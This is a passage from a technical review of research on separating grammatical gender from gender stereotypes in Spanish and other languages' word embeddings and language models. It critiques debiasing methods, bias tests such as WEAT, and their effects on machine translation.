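The occupation score is based on 100 pairs in each language, none of which were used to estimate d_g. For the noun score, the researchers estimated d_g on four fifths of the nouns and tested it on the rest. They then took the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. The table shows averages over all models, contexts and weightings.

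| Estimate of the grammatical direction | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

LDA preserved the occupations best, mainly because it removed so little, and a method that removed nothing would preserve them perfectly. The difference of averages clearly worked best overall. The next table gives its results for each model without weighting.

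| Model | Templates: nouns | Templates: occupations | Templates: combined | Wikipedia: nouns | Wikipedia: occupations | Wikipedia: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BETO | 0.980 | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.939 |
| Spanish, mBERT | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.812 | 0.884 |
| Spanish, XLM-RoBERTa | 0.957 | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.948 | 0.859 | 0.901 |
| French, CamemBERT | 0.989 | 0.784 | 0.875 | 0.982 | 0.729 | 0.837 |
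| French, mBERT | 0.968 | 0.767 | 0.855 | 0.957 | 0.742 | 0.836 |
| French, XLM-RoBERTa | 0.980 | 0.759 | 0.855 | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.860 |

Xiao and Li conclude that templates give a better grammatical direction than natural text in every case. Their figures support this only for noun reduction, where the advantage is at most 0.016. On the combined score, their main measure, Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six settings. Natural text evidently contaminates the direction less than they expected.

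### What the scores measure

The equations in the paper can't have produced these figures. They subtract a vector's component along d_g and then measure the gap along d_g, where no component remains, so every method would score exactly 1 for nouns and 0 for occupations. According to a later passage, the gap lies along the "raw semantic gender direction", a different axis that separates words for men from words for women. This reading fits the figures, so the rest of this discussion uses it.

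On that reading, the victory of the simplest estimate is almost guaranteed. Let μ_m and μ_f be the average masculine and feminine vectors. If d_g points along μ_m − μ_f, subtracting the component along d_g turns the difference between the averages into

(μ_m − μ_f) − (μ_m − μ_f) = 0

The two averages now coincide along every axis, including the semantic one. The match is exact for the nouns used to compute d_g, before any rescaling, and almost exact for a held-out fifth of a large and similar list. LDA and the support vector machine yield other directions, so removing those leaves part of the difference in place. Because the winning method deletes exactly what the score measures, Xiao and Li's comparison can't support their inference that grammatical gender is better described as a shift between two populations than as a boundary between two classes. The method may still be a good one. *Better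 Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* used the same kind of projection to hide gender from linear classifiers in English.

The occupation score is more informative, because nothing guarantees a high value. Let D be the difference between the average masculine and feminine occupation vectors, and d_s the semantic direction. Again ignoring rescaling, the score is

preservation = 1 − (D · d_g)(d_g · d_s) / (D · d_s)

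The loss therefore depends on how much the two directions overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D · d_g is 0.4 and D · d_s is 0.5. An overlap of 0.1 then gives a preservation of 0.92, and an overlap of 0.389 gives 0.69. BETO's score of 0.92 suggests that its grammatical direction, learned from nouns for things, overlaps little with the axis on which *profesor* and *profesora* differ. This is evidence that the two are geometrically separate, though the evidence is weaker for the other models.

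Xiao and Li's result is not evidence that grammar and bias have been separated. A semantic axis computed from Spanish words for men and women also captures some grammatical agreement, so part of the preserved gap may be grammatical. The gap also reflects both the fact that a *profesora* is a woman and any stereotype about her job, and the score is higher when both are kept. Xiao and Li did not test whether the projection weakened any model's stereotypes, or whether a model could still make adjectives agree afterwards.

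### Meaning inside the grammatical signal

Even a gender direction learned only from nouns for things could encode meaning, if meaning helps determine a noun's gender. Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested for this by checking whether gender learned in one language helps predict gender in another. An Italian noun and its Russian translation rarely share an ending, so successful transfer between the two languages must depend on something more abstract than endings.

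They trained classifiers on mBERT's vectors for nouns in Arabic, Beja (a language of north-east Africa), Danish, German, Greek, Italian and Russian. For a source language i and a target language j, they measured

information = H(Y_j) − H(Y_j | X_i)

Here H(Y_j) is the uncertainty about a noun's gender in the target language before anyone looks at its vector, and H(Y_j | X_i) is the uncertainty that remains after a classifier trained on the source language predicts the gender. With two equally common genders, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If 0.7 bits remain, the transferred information is 0.3 bits.

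Gender information transferred well between languages with similar sets of genders, and whether the languages belonged to the same family mattered less. The semantic aspects of gender generalised better than the formal ones, and gender information was more accessible in the higher layers of the model. Schröter and Basirat conclude that the languages largely share the abstract semantic features behind gender. However, their nouns came from ordinary annotated text, and they did not exclude words for people. A classifier that had learned only to distinguish words for men from words for women would also transfer between Italian and Russian, so the result does not show how much meaning the gender of *mesa* ("table") carries.

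Xiao and Li used only the final layer, and they acknowledge that grammatical and semantic gender may separate differently in other layers. If higher layers contain more semantic gender, an earlier layer might provide a grammatical gender direction with less semantic gender mixed in.

A single direction may also be too simple to describe grammatical gender. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) examines how language models choose German articles, which depend on case as well as gender. *Der* is masculine when its noun is the subject but feminine in the dative. Changes trained for one combination of gender and case often affected unrelated ones, and the paper concludes that models rely at least partly on memorised associations instead of an abstract rule. Spanish articles have no case, so the problem may be smaller in Spanish. Still, if a model stores agreement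 partly as many separate associations, removing one direction will miss some of them. That would be consistent with the grammatical signal that remained in static Spanish vectors after repeated removal.

### Does grammatical gender itself carry social meaning?

Even if a program isolated grammar perfectly, it would be unclear whether the female lean of *luna* belongs with grammar or with bias. Xiao and Li say that Spanish literature often links the moon with emotion and softness and the sun with strength and dominance, and they count these links as social contamination of the grammatical signal. But writers may have personified the moon as a woman partly because *luna* is feminine. If so, grammar helped cause the social association, and there is no natural boundary between the two.

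*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, as described earlier, found that gender had almost no effect on adjectives in Wikipedia once the model took the noun's meaning into account. But the vectors representing meaning may already have contained the effects of gender, in which case holding meaning constant would hide them. Stańczak and colleagues partly guarded against this by lemmatising the text and deleting all the adjectives before training the vectors, though they left the verbs in. They also repeated the analysis with representations built from WordNet, which records relations such as "a key is a kind of device" and does not depend on how people write about keys. The effect was then even smaller, at 0.00001 bits in Spanish. The Spanish WordNet representations agreed poorly with human ratings of similarity (a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.42 for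 the word vectors), but if the word vectors had been hiding an effect of gender, the effect should have been larger with WordNet.

The effect could still be stronger than the average for certain nouns, such as those for tools or body parts, and the researchers do not rule this out.

Evidence from language models seems at first to support the opposite answer. In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) asked the small open model Mistral-7B to describe common nouns with adjectives in ten languages, 50 times per noun. They translated the adjectives into English, so that *bonito* and *bonita* both became *pretty*, and trained a classifier to guess the noun's gender from them. It was right for 59.6 per cent of masculine and 68.0 per cent of feminine nouns in Spanish, and for 55.8 and 56.8 per cent in French. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. A classifier trained on the other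 nine languages was right for 58.8 per cent of nouns overall in Spanish but only 48.8 per cent in Hindi, so transfer does not beat chance in every language.

These results don't show that gender influenced the adjectives, because masculine and feminine nouns also differ in meaning, and the experiment didn't control for that. Stańczak and colleagues set out to correct this flaw. If a model describes a noun as *wooden* and *round*, a classifier can learn that such things tend to be feminine in Romance languages, even if the model didn't treat a table as female. That would also explain the transfer, since French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish often give the same gender to the same thing. The adjectives typical of masculine nouns included *dedicated* and *brave*, which suggests that some of the nouns named people.

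A better control is to compare nouns that mean the same thing but have opposite genders. In *Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception*, Flint and Ivanova chose 36, such as *llave* and *Schlüssel* (key). In fastText vectors, each noun was relatively closer to *man* in the language where it was masculine and to *woman* in the language where it was feminine. English translations showed no such difference between the two groups. The nouns were also relatively closer to adjectives that people associate with the matching gender, even though the researchers included both the masculine and the feminine form of every Spanish adjective that has two. This effect was much weaker in German, and with BERT vectors it was consistent only in Spanish.

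They then asked 432 people to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female adjective for each noun. Spanish speakers tended to choose in line with grammatical gender, while the effect in German was not significant. In Spanish, grammatical gender influenced the choice even after the analysis controlled for the similarity of the word vectors. However, two of the twelve Spanish adjectives were *masculino* and *femenino*, which are also the names of the grammatical genders, so someone who calls a key *femenina* may be stating the noun's grammatical gender. None of the German adjectives also names a grammatical gender, which could explain part of the difference between the languages.

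Experiments that avoid adjectives have not settled the matter either. In *Does grammatical gender affect object concepts?* (2022), Elpers, Jensen and Holmes repeated an experiment in which people matched pictures of objects with pictures of a man or a woman. Flint and Ivanova report that the team did not reproduce the original effect of grammatical gender but did find an effect in an artificial learning task. New grammatical categories may therefore create associations in the laboratory that have little influence on how speakers think about familiar objects.

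The results from people and text conflict less than they seem to. When people are forced to choose between *macho* and *sensual* to describe a key, their answers can reveal a faint association that would almost never affect what anybody writes about keys. The adjectives in Wikipedia are better evidence about the text models learn from, and grammatical gender has a negligible independent effect on them. The female lean of the Spanish vector for *llave* ("key") therefore probably comes almost entirely from grammatical agreement, so removing this lean from nouns for things loses little social meaning.

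### Grammatical gender and pictures of people

For nouns that refer to people, grammatical gender does affect what models produce, even where it shouldn't. *Beyond Content* comes closest to using the rare nouns whose grammatical gender can differ from the sex of the person they describe. Its 200 words, 40 in each of five languages, have a grammatical gender that conflicts with a stereotype. For example, the French *une sentinelle* (a guard) is feminine, although most people imagine a man. In April 2025, the researchers had three image programs draw a single person for each word, and compared the results with those for English translations. Three other models labelled the sex of the person in each image, and at least two had to agree on the label. The Spanish results follow.

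| Program | Masculine words: men, English prompt (%) | Men, Spanish prompt (%) | Feminine words: women, English prompt (%) | Women, Spanish prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 10 | 85 | 15 | 39 |
| Ideogram | 11 | 72 | 28 | 41 |
| DALL-E 3 | 43 | 77 | 51 | 45 |

Across all five languages, masculine words raised the share of men from about 23 to 74 per cent. Feminine words had little effect on average. The paper's summary reports that they raised the share of women from 28 to 38 per cent, but the detailed results give an English average of 35 per cent rather than 28, which matches the 3-point increase reported in the text. DALL-E 3 drew far fewer women for feminine words in German (25 per cent) than it did in English (53 per cent).

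A general bias toward men could explain this imbalance. Suppose that prompting in a gendered language raises the share of men by b points for every noun, and that masculine gender raises it by a further g points while feminine gender lowers it by g. Then b + g = 51 for masculine words and b − g = −3 for feminine ones, which gives b = 24 and g = 27. The real effects may not simply add, and the masculine and feminine words had different meanings. But the calculation shows that grammatical gender could have a large effect on feminine words even though the share of men for those words barely changed.

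The prompts also contained other gendered words. The French template for feminine nouns describes *une seule* (a single) person who is *engagée* (engaged) in work, so the articles and participles may have influenced the picture more than the noun did. French writers who use such forms about a person usually mean a woman, so an image program that draws one is following a pattern that normally holds. Some of the chosen nouns are also doubtful. The Spanish *el celebrante*, listed as stereotypically female, most often means the priest who says Mass. Even so, the experiment indicates that these programs do not separate grammatical gender from sex when they draw people.

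### What would settle the question

Research still lacks an experiment that varies grammatical gender and sex independently and measures how a model responds. Contextual embeddings make this possible with the few Spanish nouns whose grammatical gender doesn't depend on the person's sex. In *la víctima, Juan, estaba cansada* (the victim, Juan, was tired), the adjective has to be feminine although the victim is a man. The experiment could change the sex by replacing *Juan* with *María*, or the grammatical gender by replacing *la víctima* with *el personaje* (the character), while keeping the other fixed.

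A researcher could estimate one direction for grammatical gender and another for stereotypes, remove each separately inside the model, and test whether adjectives still agree, whether the model still treats Juan as a man, and whether it still treats a nurse of unknown sex as a woman. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage any intervention does. If removing the grammatical direction harms only agreement, and correcting for stereotypes changes only how the model treats the nurse, the two signals are separate enough to remove the bias alone. If every correction that weakens the stereotype also disturbs agreement, no choice of direction will remove only the bias.

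Brinkmann and colleagues offer a suitable tool. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned features:

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

Each v_i is a direction, f_i is the strength of that feature in the current sentence, b is a constant and ε is the error. Most strengths are zero, so a researcher can switch off individual features and observe the effect. When the team removed only the features that languages share, the accuracy of classifiers for grammatical concepts fell to near chance. The team has not reported whether its gender features respond to the grammatical gender of *víctima* or to the sex of the victim. Sentences that use the word for Juan and for María would show which.

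A second experiment could test what causes a noun's gender lean. A rewriting program like that of Zmigrod and colleagues could randomly assign new genders to all the nouns for things in a large Spanish text and change every article and adjective to match, so that *la luna blanca* might become *el luna blanco*. The researcher would then train static vectors on both versions. If *luna* loses its female lean in the new text, agreement caused it. If the lean survives, it comes from what people write about the moon, which is a reason to remove it when correcting for social bias. The result would not show whether Spanish grammar first led writers to imagine the moon as a woman, but correcting the vectors doesn't depend on that.

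## Do the tests of bias and quality measure what they claim to?

Most of the tests available for checking whether grammatical gender has been separated from bias come from research on English. In English, a word that lies close to *she* usually has some association with women, but in Spanish the word may simply be grammatically feminine. These tests can therefore give a bad score because of harmless grammar, and they can also miss stereotypes that are present.

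### Grammar in the WEAT score

Take an invented case. A text associates science with men strongly enough to move each science word 0.05 towards the words for men. All the science words on the test list are feminine nouns, and agreement moves each of them 0.08 towards the words for women. If the humanities words have no lean on average, the comparison gives

0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03

or 0.03 towards women. A researcher would conclude that the text mildly associates science with women, when it does the opposite.

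The score depends on which nouns are on the list. If a share f of the science words is feminine, the score is

0.05 + 0.08 × (1 − 2f)

With only masculine nouns, it would be 0.13. On a list of eight words, it is 0.01 with six feminine nouns and −0.01 with seven, so replacing a single word reverses the finding. The permutation test doesn't prevent this problem, because a difference between the two lists that comes from grammar can also produce a low p-value.

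The obvious repair is to use lists with equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns. The grammatical shifts then cancel in the averages, and the score returns to 0.05. They do not cancel in the effect size, because its formula divides by the spread of all the words. Suppose that words within each list also vary by 0.03 for reasons unrelated to gender. Without and with grammatical gender, the effect sizes are

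d = 0.05 / √(0.03² + 0.025²) = 1.28

d = 0.05 / √(0.03² + 0.025² + 0.08²) = 0.56

The same stereotype counts as large in a language without grammatical gender but medium in one with it. Balanced word lists can correct the direction of a Spanish result, but they don't make its size comparable to that of an English result.

Something like the invented case happened in Polish. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan report that Toney-Wails and Caliskan ran the science test on Polish vectors and found science closer to women and the humanities closer to men, the reverse of what psychologists find in people. The science words in the test were mostly feminine. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan measured an effect size of −0.26, which rose to −0.07 (p = 0.58) after they removed grammatical gender from the vectors.

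Grammar therefore explains part of the anomaly, but the expected stereotype did not appear when the grammatical gender signal was removed. The removal was also incomplete, since the association between Polish nouns for things and words of the matching gender only fell from 1.85 to 1.34. The researchers suspect that a method built for two classes misses some of the signal because Polish has three genders in the singular and two in the plural.

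### Are human scores a fair standard?

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan judged the corrected vectors against people's scores on the Implicit Association Test. This is somewhat reasonable because the science word lists come from that test's website and the human scores do not depend on anyone's choice of vectors. People in Poland scored 0.49 for associating science with men, the highest of the five countries.

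The comparison is weak, however, because all ten human scores are positive, ranging from 0.33 to 0.49. Any method that raises WEAT scores will tend to make their signs agree with the human ones. Seven of the ten vector scores already had the right sign before the removal of grammatical gender, and by the researchers' count eight did afterwards. The additional one was Italian science, which rose from −0.01 to a statistically insignificant 0.35. Adding 0.33 to every original score would have made all ten signs agree.

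The sizes of the scores offer no further support. After the removal, the Spanish vectors had the strongest career stereotype of the five languages, while Spanish speakers had the weakest in the human test. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan warn against comparing sizes. The populations also don't match well, because the human science scores are for countries, but Spanish text on the web comes from Latin America as well as Spain.

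Human scores are therefore a reasonable check for a result as odd as the Polish one, but they cannot show that a corrected score is accurate. The training text would be a more direct standard, since vectors are supposed to reflect it. A researcher could count how often sentences about women and sentences about men mention each science, using a language model to identify the people, as Derner and colleagues did for Spanish. Grammatical agreement, as in *la astronomía*, would not affect that count.

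### Replacing the clustering test

Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test has the same flaw as WEAT, because gender agreement alone can sort Spanish words into clusters. A correction that removed every stereotype but kept agreement would fail the test, and one that erased agreement might pass.

The simplest replacement is to cluster words of one gender only. The list might contain *enfermera*, *secretaria* and *niñera* (nanny) along with *ingeniera*, *carpintera* and *bombera* (firefighter). All six are feminine, so agreement can't separate the stereotypically female jobs from the stereotypically male ones, and chance accuracy is 50 per cent. Subject matter could still separate them, because nurses and nannies both look after people. Choosing pairs from one field, such as *enfermera* and *cirujana* (surgeon), would help, as would comparing the results before and after correction.

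For a stricter test, a researcher can train a classifier to distinguish stereotypically female from stereotypically male jobs using only feminine forms, then test it on the masculine forms of other professions. Grammatical gender is constant within each set, so the classifier can't use it to tell the jobs apart. If the classifier still succeeds, the vectors for both forms share information about the stereotype or a topic linked with it.

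Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan's matched noun pairs, such as the Italian *molecola* (molecule, feminine) and *atomo* (atom, masculine), could provide a baseline for the original clustering test. If a program can separate these nouns by gender almost perfectly, grammar alone is enough to produce clusters. Banerjee and colleagues' figure of 95.9 per cent for Spanish after Double-Hard Debias needs this baseline, because it would not be evidence of remaining bias if the matched nouns clustered equally well after the same treatment.

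### Tests that hide a word

Contextual models have no single vector for each word, so many tests hide a word in a sentence and compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, applied one such test to English and German versions of BERT:

1. Hide *he* in "he is a kindergarten teacher" and record the probability that the model gives to *he*.
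2. Hide the profession as well and record the probability again.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.

If the probability of *he* is 0.2 with the profession visible and 0.4 without it, the score is log(0.5), or −0.69, which means the profession makes *he* less likely.

Bartl and colleagues used US employment statistics to choose 20 professions with the highest share of women, 20 with the lowest and 20 close to an even split. They combined these with five sentence templates and 18 words for people to make 5,400 sentences in each language. The table shows the average scores.

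| Professions | English: words for women | English: words for men | German: words for women | German: words for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the employment figures, but also lean towards men in the balanced professions. The German scores hardly vary with the profession. In a German sentence such as *meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau, hatte einen guten Arbeitstag* (my mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work), the article and the ending *-frau* show that the hidden person is a woman. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the German scores are similar across professions because the word for the profession agrees in gender with the person.

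In principle, comparing professions should cancel out the effect of grammar, since every feminine form gives the same clue. It probably fails here because the clue is too strong. Once *die Feuerwehrfrau* has made it almost certain that the person is a woman, a stereotype about firefighters can barely change the probability. The flat German scores are therefore not evidence that German BERT is free of stereotypes. They also left Bartl and colleagues without a usable measure for a correction in German. Galea and Borg describe their rewriting of training text as less successful in German, but the problem is at least partly in the measurement.

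Spanish has the same problem. Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2023), in *MarIA and BETO are sexist*, first tried to translate the English tests. Changing the person's gender in "this woman, the dental assistant, had a good day at work" changes one word in English, but in Spanish it can change articles, nouns and adjectives, and each change affects the probability of the sentence. So they designed a test that states the person's gender and hides an adjective instead.

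One study used 96 templates, each with a male and a female version, and took the ten most likely adjectives from each of 20 models. One measure gave the first adjective 10 points, the second 9, and so on, while another used the adjectives' probabilities. The study then grouped the adjectives by meaning and compared the totals for men and women. The differences mainly concerned physical appearance, and the amount of bias varied between models.

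This design suits Spanish much better. If *guapo* and *guapa* (good-looking) belong to the same category, the agreement between the adjective and the person does not directly affect the comparison. Some differences will still not reflect bias, because only a woman is likely to be *embarazada* (pregnant). The way models divide words into tokens, the units they process, might also affect the results. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues ask whether storing some words whole and others in pieces affects men and women equally. If *trabajador* (hard-working) is one token and *trabajadora* is two, a test that fills the gap with a single token can produce only the masculine form.

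Another approach is to state a person's gender explicitly and check whether the model uses that information. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and saved copies during training. They used a linear support vector machine to find a gender direction in the vectors of clearly male and female words from ordinary text. They then checked whether the vector for *loodgieter* (plumber) in *zij is een loodgieter* (she is a plumber) lay on the female side.

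Gender became clearly separable after about 20 passes through the training text. But the final model placed professions on the correct side far more often when the pronoun matched the stereotype. Generic job titles tended to stay on the male side even after *zij* ("she").

The pronoun determines the correct answer, so this test doesn't need human ratings of stereotypes. But it doesn't fully separate stereotype from grammar. Unmarked Dutch job titles were historically masculine, and many have a distinct feminine form, so the vector for *loodgieter* could lean male because of the word's form as well as beliefs about plumbers. Klein and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the gender direction they examined. The model might store the plumber's sex in the vector for *zij* and use it from there, so it could still get a later pronoun right even if the noun's vector were wrong.

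### EuroGEST and the masculine default

A general preference for masculine forms complicates all these tests. In *Gendered Grammar or Ingrained Bias?*, Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson (2024) examined occupation words in Icelandic language models and found a strong overall preference for the masculine, although some occupations consistently favoured the masculine and others the feminine. Icelandic uses the masculine for mixed groups, so the overall preference may largely reflect that convention. The differences between occupations are better evidence of stereotypes than the overall preference is.

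Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, apply this reasoning to English and 29 other European languages. They start from an existing set of 3,565 English sentences that illustrate 16 stereotypes without revealing the speaker's gender, such as "I am emotional". For the 20 languages that mark gender on nouns, adjectives or verbs, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put each sentence after "the man said" and after "the woman said", and translate both versions automatically.
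2. If the two translations of the sentence are identical, label it neutral.
3. If they differ by at most two letters in one word, like *cansado* and *cansada*, keep them as a masculine and feminine pair.
4. Discard the rest.

This produced 14,538 gendered pairs. There are also 56,497 neutral sentences, which get their gender from an added phrase like "he said" or "she said".

Rowe and colleagues score each pair by the probability a model gives the masculine version relative to the feminine one. The score is 0.5 if both are equally likely and approaches 1 as the masculine becomes more likely. They expect most models to give the masculine a higher probability, because its forms are more common and often need fewer tokens. They therefore use the average score over seven stereotypes about men and seven about women as the model's default. If the default is 0.60 and sentences about being neat score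 0.45, the score is 0.15 below the default, in the direction of the stereotype that women are neat.

Across 24 models, 13 of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and training models to follow instructions did not reliably weaken the stereotypes.

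The test treats a masculine adjective as evidence that the speaker is a man, so one can object that its labels equate grammatical with semantic gender. Expert translators agreed with 94.5 per cent of the labels in the gendered languages, but this does not answer the objection, because they were judging whether the subject was grammatically masculine, feminine or neutral. The objection has less force for most of the sentences because they are in the first person, and someone who says *estoy cansado* is normally a man. The generic masculine is a much greater problem for plural nouns like *los profesores*.

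The results also give some reassurance that the pattern does not come only from grammar. Models favoured the masculine less for stereotypes about women whether the gender came from an adjective, from *he* and *she*, or from "the man" and "the woman". In English, those added phrases state the speaker's sex without grammatical agreement, so a purely grammatical pattern should not appear there.

The labels are less reliable when a sentence mentions a romantic partner. An automatic translator may translate the partner as *novia* (girlfriend) when the speaker is male and *novio* (boyfriend) when the speaker is female, so the only gendered word in a sentence labeled masculine is feminine. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the models they test probably reflect the same assumption about couples. That reply justifies the label only if a model does infer a male speaker from *novia*.

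Comparisons between languages have a further weakness, because the score uses the average log-probability per token. Suppose a model finds the masculine version of a sentence about seven times as likely as the feminine one, a difference of 2 in log-probability. The average difference per token is 0.4 if the sentence has five tokens, which gives a score of 0.60, but 0.1 if it has 20, which gives 0.52. A language whose words break into more tokens can therefore appear less biased.

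The overall stereotype rate has a similar problem because it divides the average score for male stereotypes by the average for female ones. A language with averages of 0.5 and 0.4 gets a rate of 1.25. A language with a stronger masculine default and averages of 0.9 and 0.8 gets only 1.13, although the gap is also 0.1. The ranking of stereotypes within one language and the comparison of five sizes of the same model are more reliable than the ranking of languages.

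Recording the two kinds of gender separately would remove the ambiguity in the labels. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) does this for English sentences and their Italian translations. An annotator marks each person in the English as male, female or ambiguous, and marks an Italian word as masculine or feminine only if its form shows gender. Words that refer to the same person share a number. In one translation, "you" is described first as *asciutta* (dry, feminine) and then as *bravo* (good, masculine). A single label for the sentence would miss this inconsistency.

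Rescigno and colleagues also argue that tests of gender bias make sense only for people and other living things, since the gender of a noun for a thing is purely grammatical. This rule is sound for translation, because Italian leaves no choice about the gender of *tavolo* (table), but it is too strict for word vectors. Zhou and colleagues found that *perfume*, a masculine noun in Spanish, was on the female side of their semantic axis.

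### What quality tests miss

Grammatical gender distorts the tests of bias but hardly affects the usual tests of quality. A correction for bias can therefore destroy gender agreement without lowering quality scores.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan's Spanish vectors, for example, solved as many analogies as before, even though classifiers could no longer recognise the gender of inanimate nouns. An engineer who wants to use the vectors to write Spanish could easily misread the analogy score to mean that nothing was lost.

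If a correction removed all information about feminine gender from the vector for *mesa* (table), the quality tests would miss the change. The analogies are about families and capital cities and don't include the word. The word similarity test compares its closeness to *silla* (chair) with people's ratings, which are based on the objects rather than the nouns' genders. In the translation test, the nearest English word would still be *table*. If the correction also gave *sobrino* (nephew) and *sobrina* (niece) the same vector, the family analogies would detect the loss, but the translation test would detect it only if *nephew* and *niece* were among its words.

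Classifying nouns by gender detects lost agreement, but accuracy is a coarse measure. If masculine and feminine nouns form two equally large, bell-shaped groups along one line, the best possible accuracy depends on the distance between the groups divided by the standard deviation within each. At a ratio of 4, accuracy is 97.7 per cent. Reducing the distance by a quarter lowers accuracy to 93.3 per cent, and halving it lowers accuracy only to 84.1 per cent. A small drop in accuracy can therefore reflect a large loss of grammatical information, so the distance is worth reporting too.

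A classifier also cannot show that a program will use the information. A more practical test would check whether the program gives *blanca* (white) a higher probability than *blanco* after *mesa*, with no article to reveal the noun's gender. The test should include nouns like *mano* and *mapa*, whose endings suggest the wrong gender, because a program could get *mesa* right from its ending alone.

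### What a fair evaluation would report

A fair evaluation of a correction needs four results together, because each can look good while another is bad.

| Result | Possible tests in Spanish | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | WEAT with gender-balanced lists; clustering within one gender | Jobs keep their stereotypes although the grammar has changed |
| Asymmetry between forms | Lean of each masculine and feminine pair, profession by profession | *Enfermera* stays further from the middle than *enfermero* |
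| Meaning | Word similarity, family analogies, translation | The correction damages the vectors in general |
| Grammar | Gender classification of nouns for things; choice of adjective form | The vectors no longer support agreement |

Deleting all gender information could give excellent results in the first two rows and good results for word similarity, but the grammar tests would show the damage. Zhou and colleagues' Shift method should do well on asymmetry and grammar, but clustering words within one gender could reveal stereotypes it left behind. Asymmetry should be reported separately for each profession, because biases in opposite directions cancel out in a total.

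These tests must also use different words from the correction. In *Unpacking Bias*, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez (2024) found that in the usual English set-up, all 40 words that represent men and women in the bias tests also define the gender direction. They compare this to testing a program on its training data. Five test words, including *maid* and *heroine*, were on the list of words that debiasing leaves alone, although the tests were designed for them to become neutral. Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez instead split 24 pairs, such as *aunt* and *uncle*, equally between correction and testing. A Spanish version would have to keep both forms of a noun in the same half. Otherwise, a correction built with *enfermero* could score well because of its effect on *enfermera*.

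They also found that rescaling every English vector to length 1, without any debiasing, lowered one measure of bias from 0.227 to 0.034. That measure multiplies a supposedly neutral word's vector by the difference between the vectors of a male and a female word, so shorter vectors give smaller scores. The WEAT score stayed at 0.845 because it uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length. Hard debiasing includes this rescaling, so a comparison between methods should restore the original lengths or rescale all the vectors.

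The four results should not become a single average, because their importance depends on what the vectors are for.

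## Do corrections change translations and generated text?

Engineers usually put word vectors into a program that classifies, translates or writes, and a correction is worth making if that program then treats women and men more fairly. Better scores on the vectors don't guarantee this. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that metrics like WEAT, which examine only the vectors, don't correlate with bias in the programs that use them. Zhao and colleagues narrowed the gap between women and men when a program predicted occupations from Spanish biographies, but that program only had to pick a label. A program that translates into Spanish has to write sentences, so it can also get the grammar wrong.

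Translating into Spanish can require choosing a gender that the English doesn't specify. *The assistant finished the work* could be about anyone, but the Spanish sentence has to begin with *el asistente* or *la asistente*. If the English specifies the gender, as in *I've known her for a long time*, choosing the wrong one is an error. Otherwise, neither choice is wrong in a single sentence, and bias becomes visible only when a program keeps choosing the same way.

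### Debiased vectors in a translation system

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, were the first to try to reduce bias in a translator by debiasing its word vectors. They trained a transformer on 16.6 million pairs of English and Spanish sentences. Its encoder processes the English and its decoder produces the Spanish, each with its own word vectors. They supplied pretrained vectors to the English side, the Spanish side or both, and compared ordinary GloVe, GloVe after hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe, a 2018 variant that confines gender information to certain dimensions during training. For Spanish, they translated the English word lists by hand and changed pairs that did not apply.

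They measured translation quality on 3,000 news sentences with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. To test gender, they wrote about a thousand sentences like "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk", varying the occupation and replacing *her* with *him*, *Mary* or *John*. After *her* or *Mary*, the correct translation of *friend* is *amiga*.

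| Vectors supplied | Side | BLEU | *Amiga* after *her* (%) | *Amiga* after *Mary* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.78 | 99.8 | 69.5 |
| GloVe | English | 30.21 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| GloVe | Spanish | 30.24 | 95.0 | 4.0 |
| GloVe | Both | 30.62 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | English | 30.16 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | Spanish | 30.09 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | Both | 29.95 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
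| GN-GloVe | English | 29.12 | 100.0 | 7.7 |
| GN-GloVe | Spanish | 30.13 | 97.2 | 51.8 |
| GN-GloVe | Both | 30.74 | 99.6 | 56.4 |

After *him* and *John*, every system wrote *amigo* at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

The paper reports a gain of up to one BLEU point, from 29.78 to 30.74. Ordinary GloVe on both sides scored 30.62, so most of the gain did not come from debiasing. Hard debiasing on both sides scored 0.67 points lower than ordinary GloVe.

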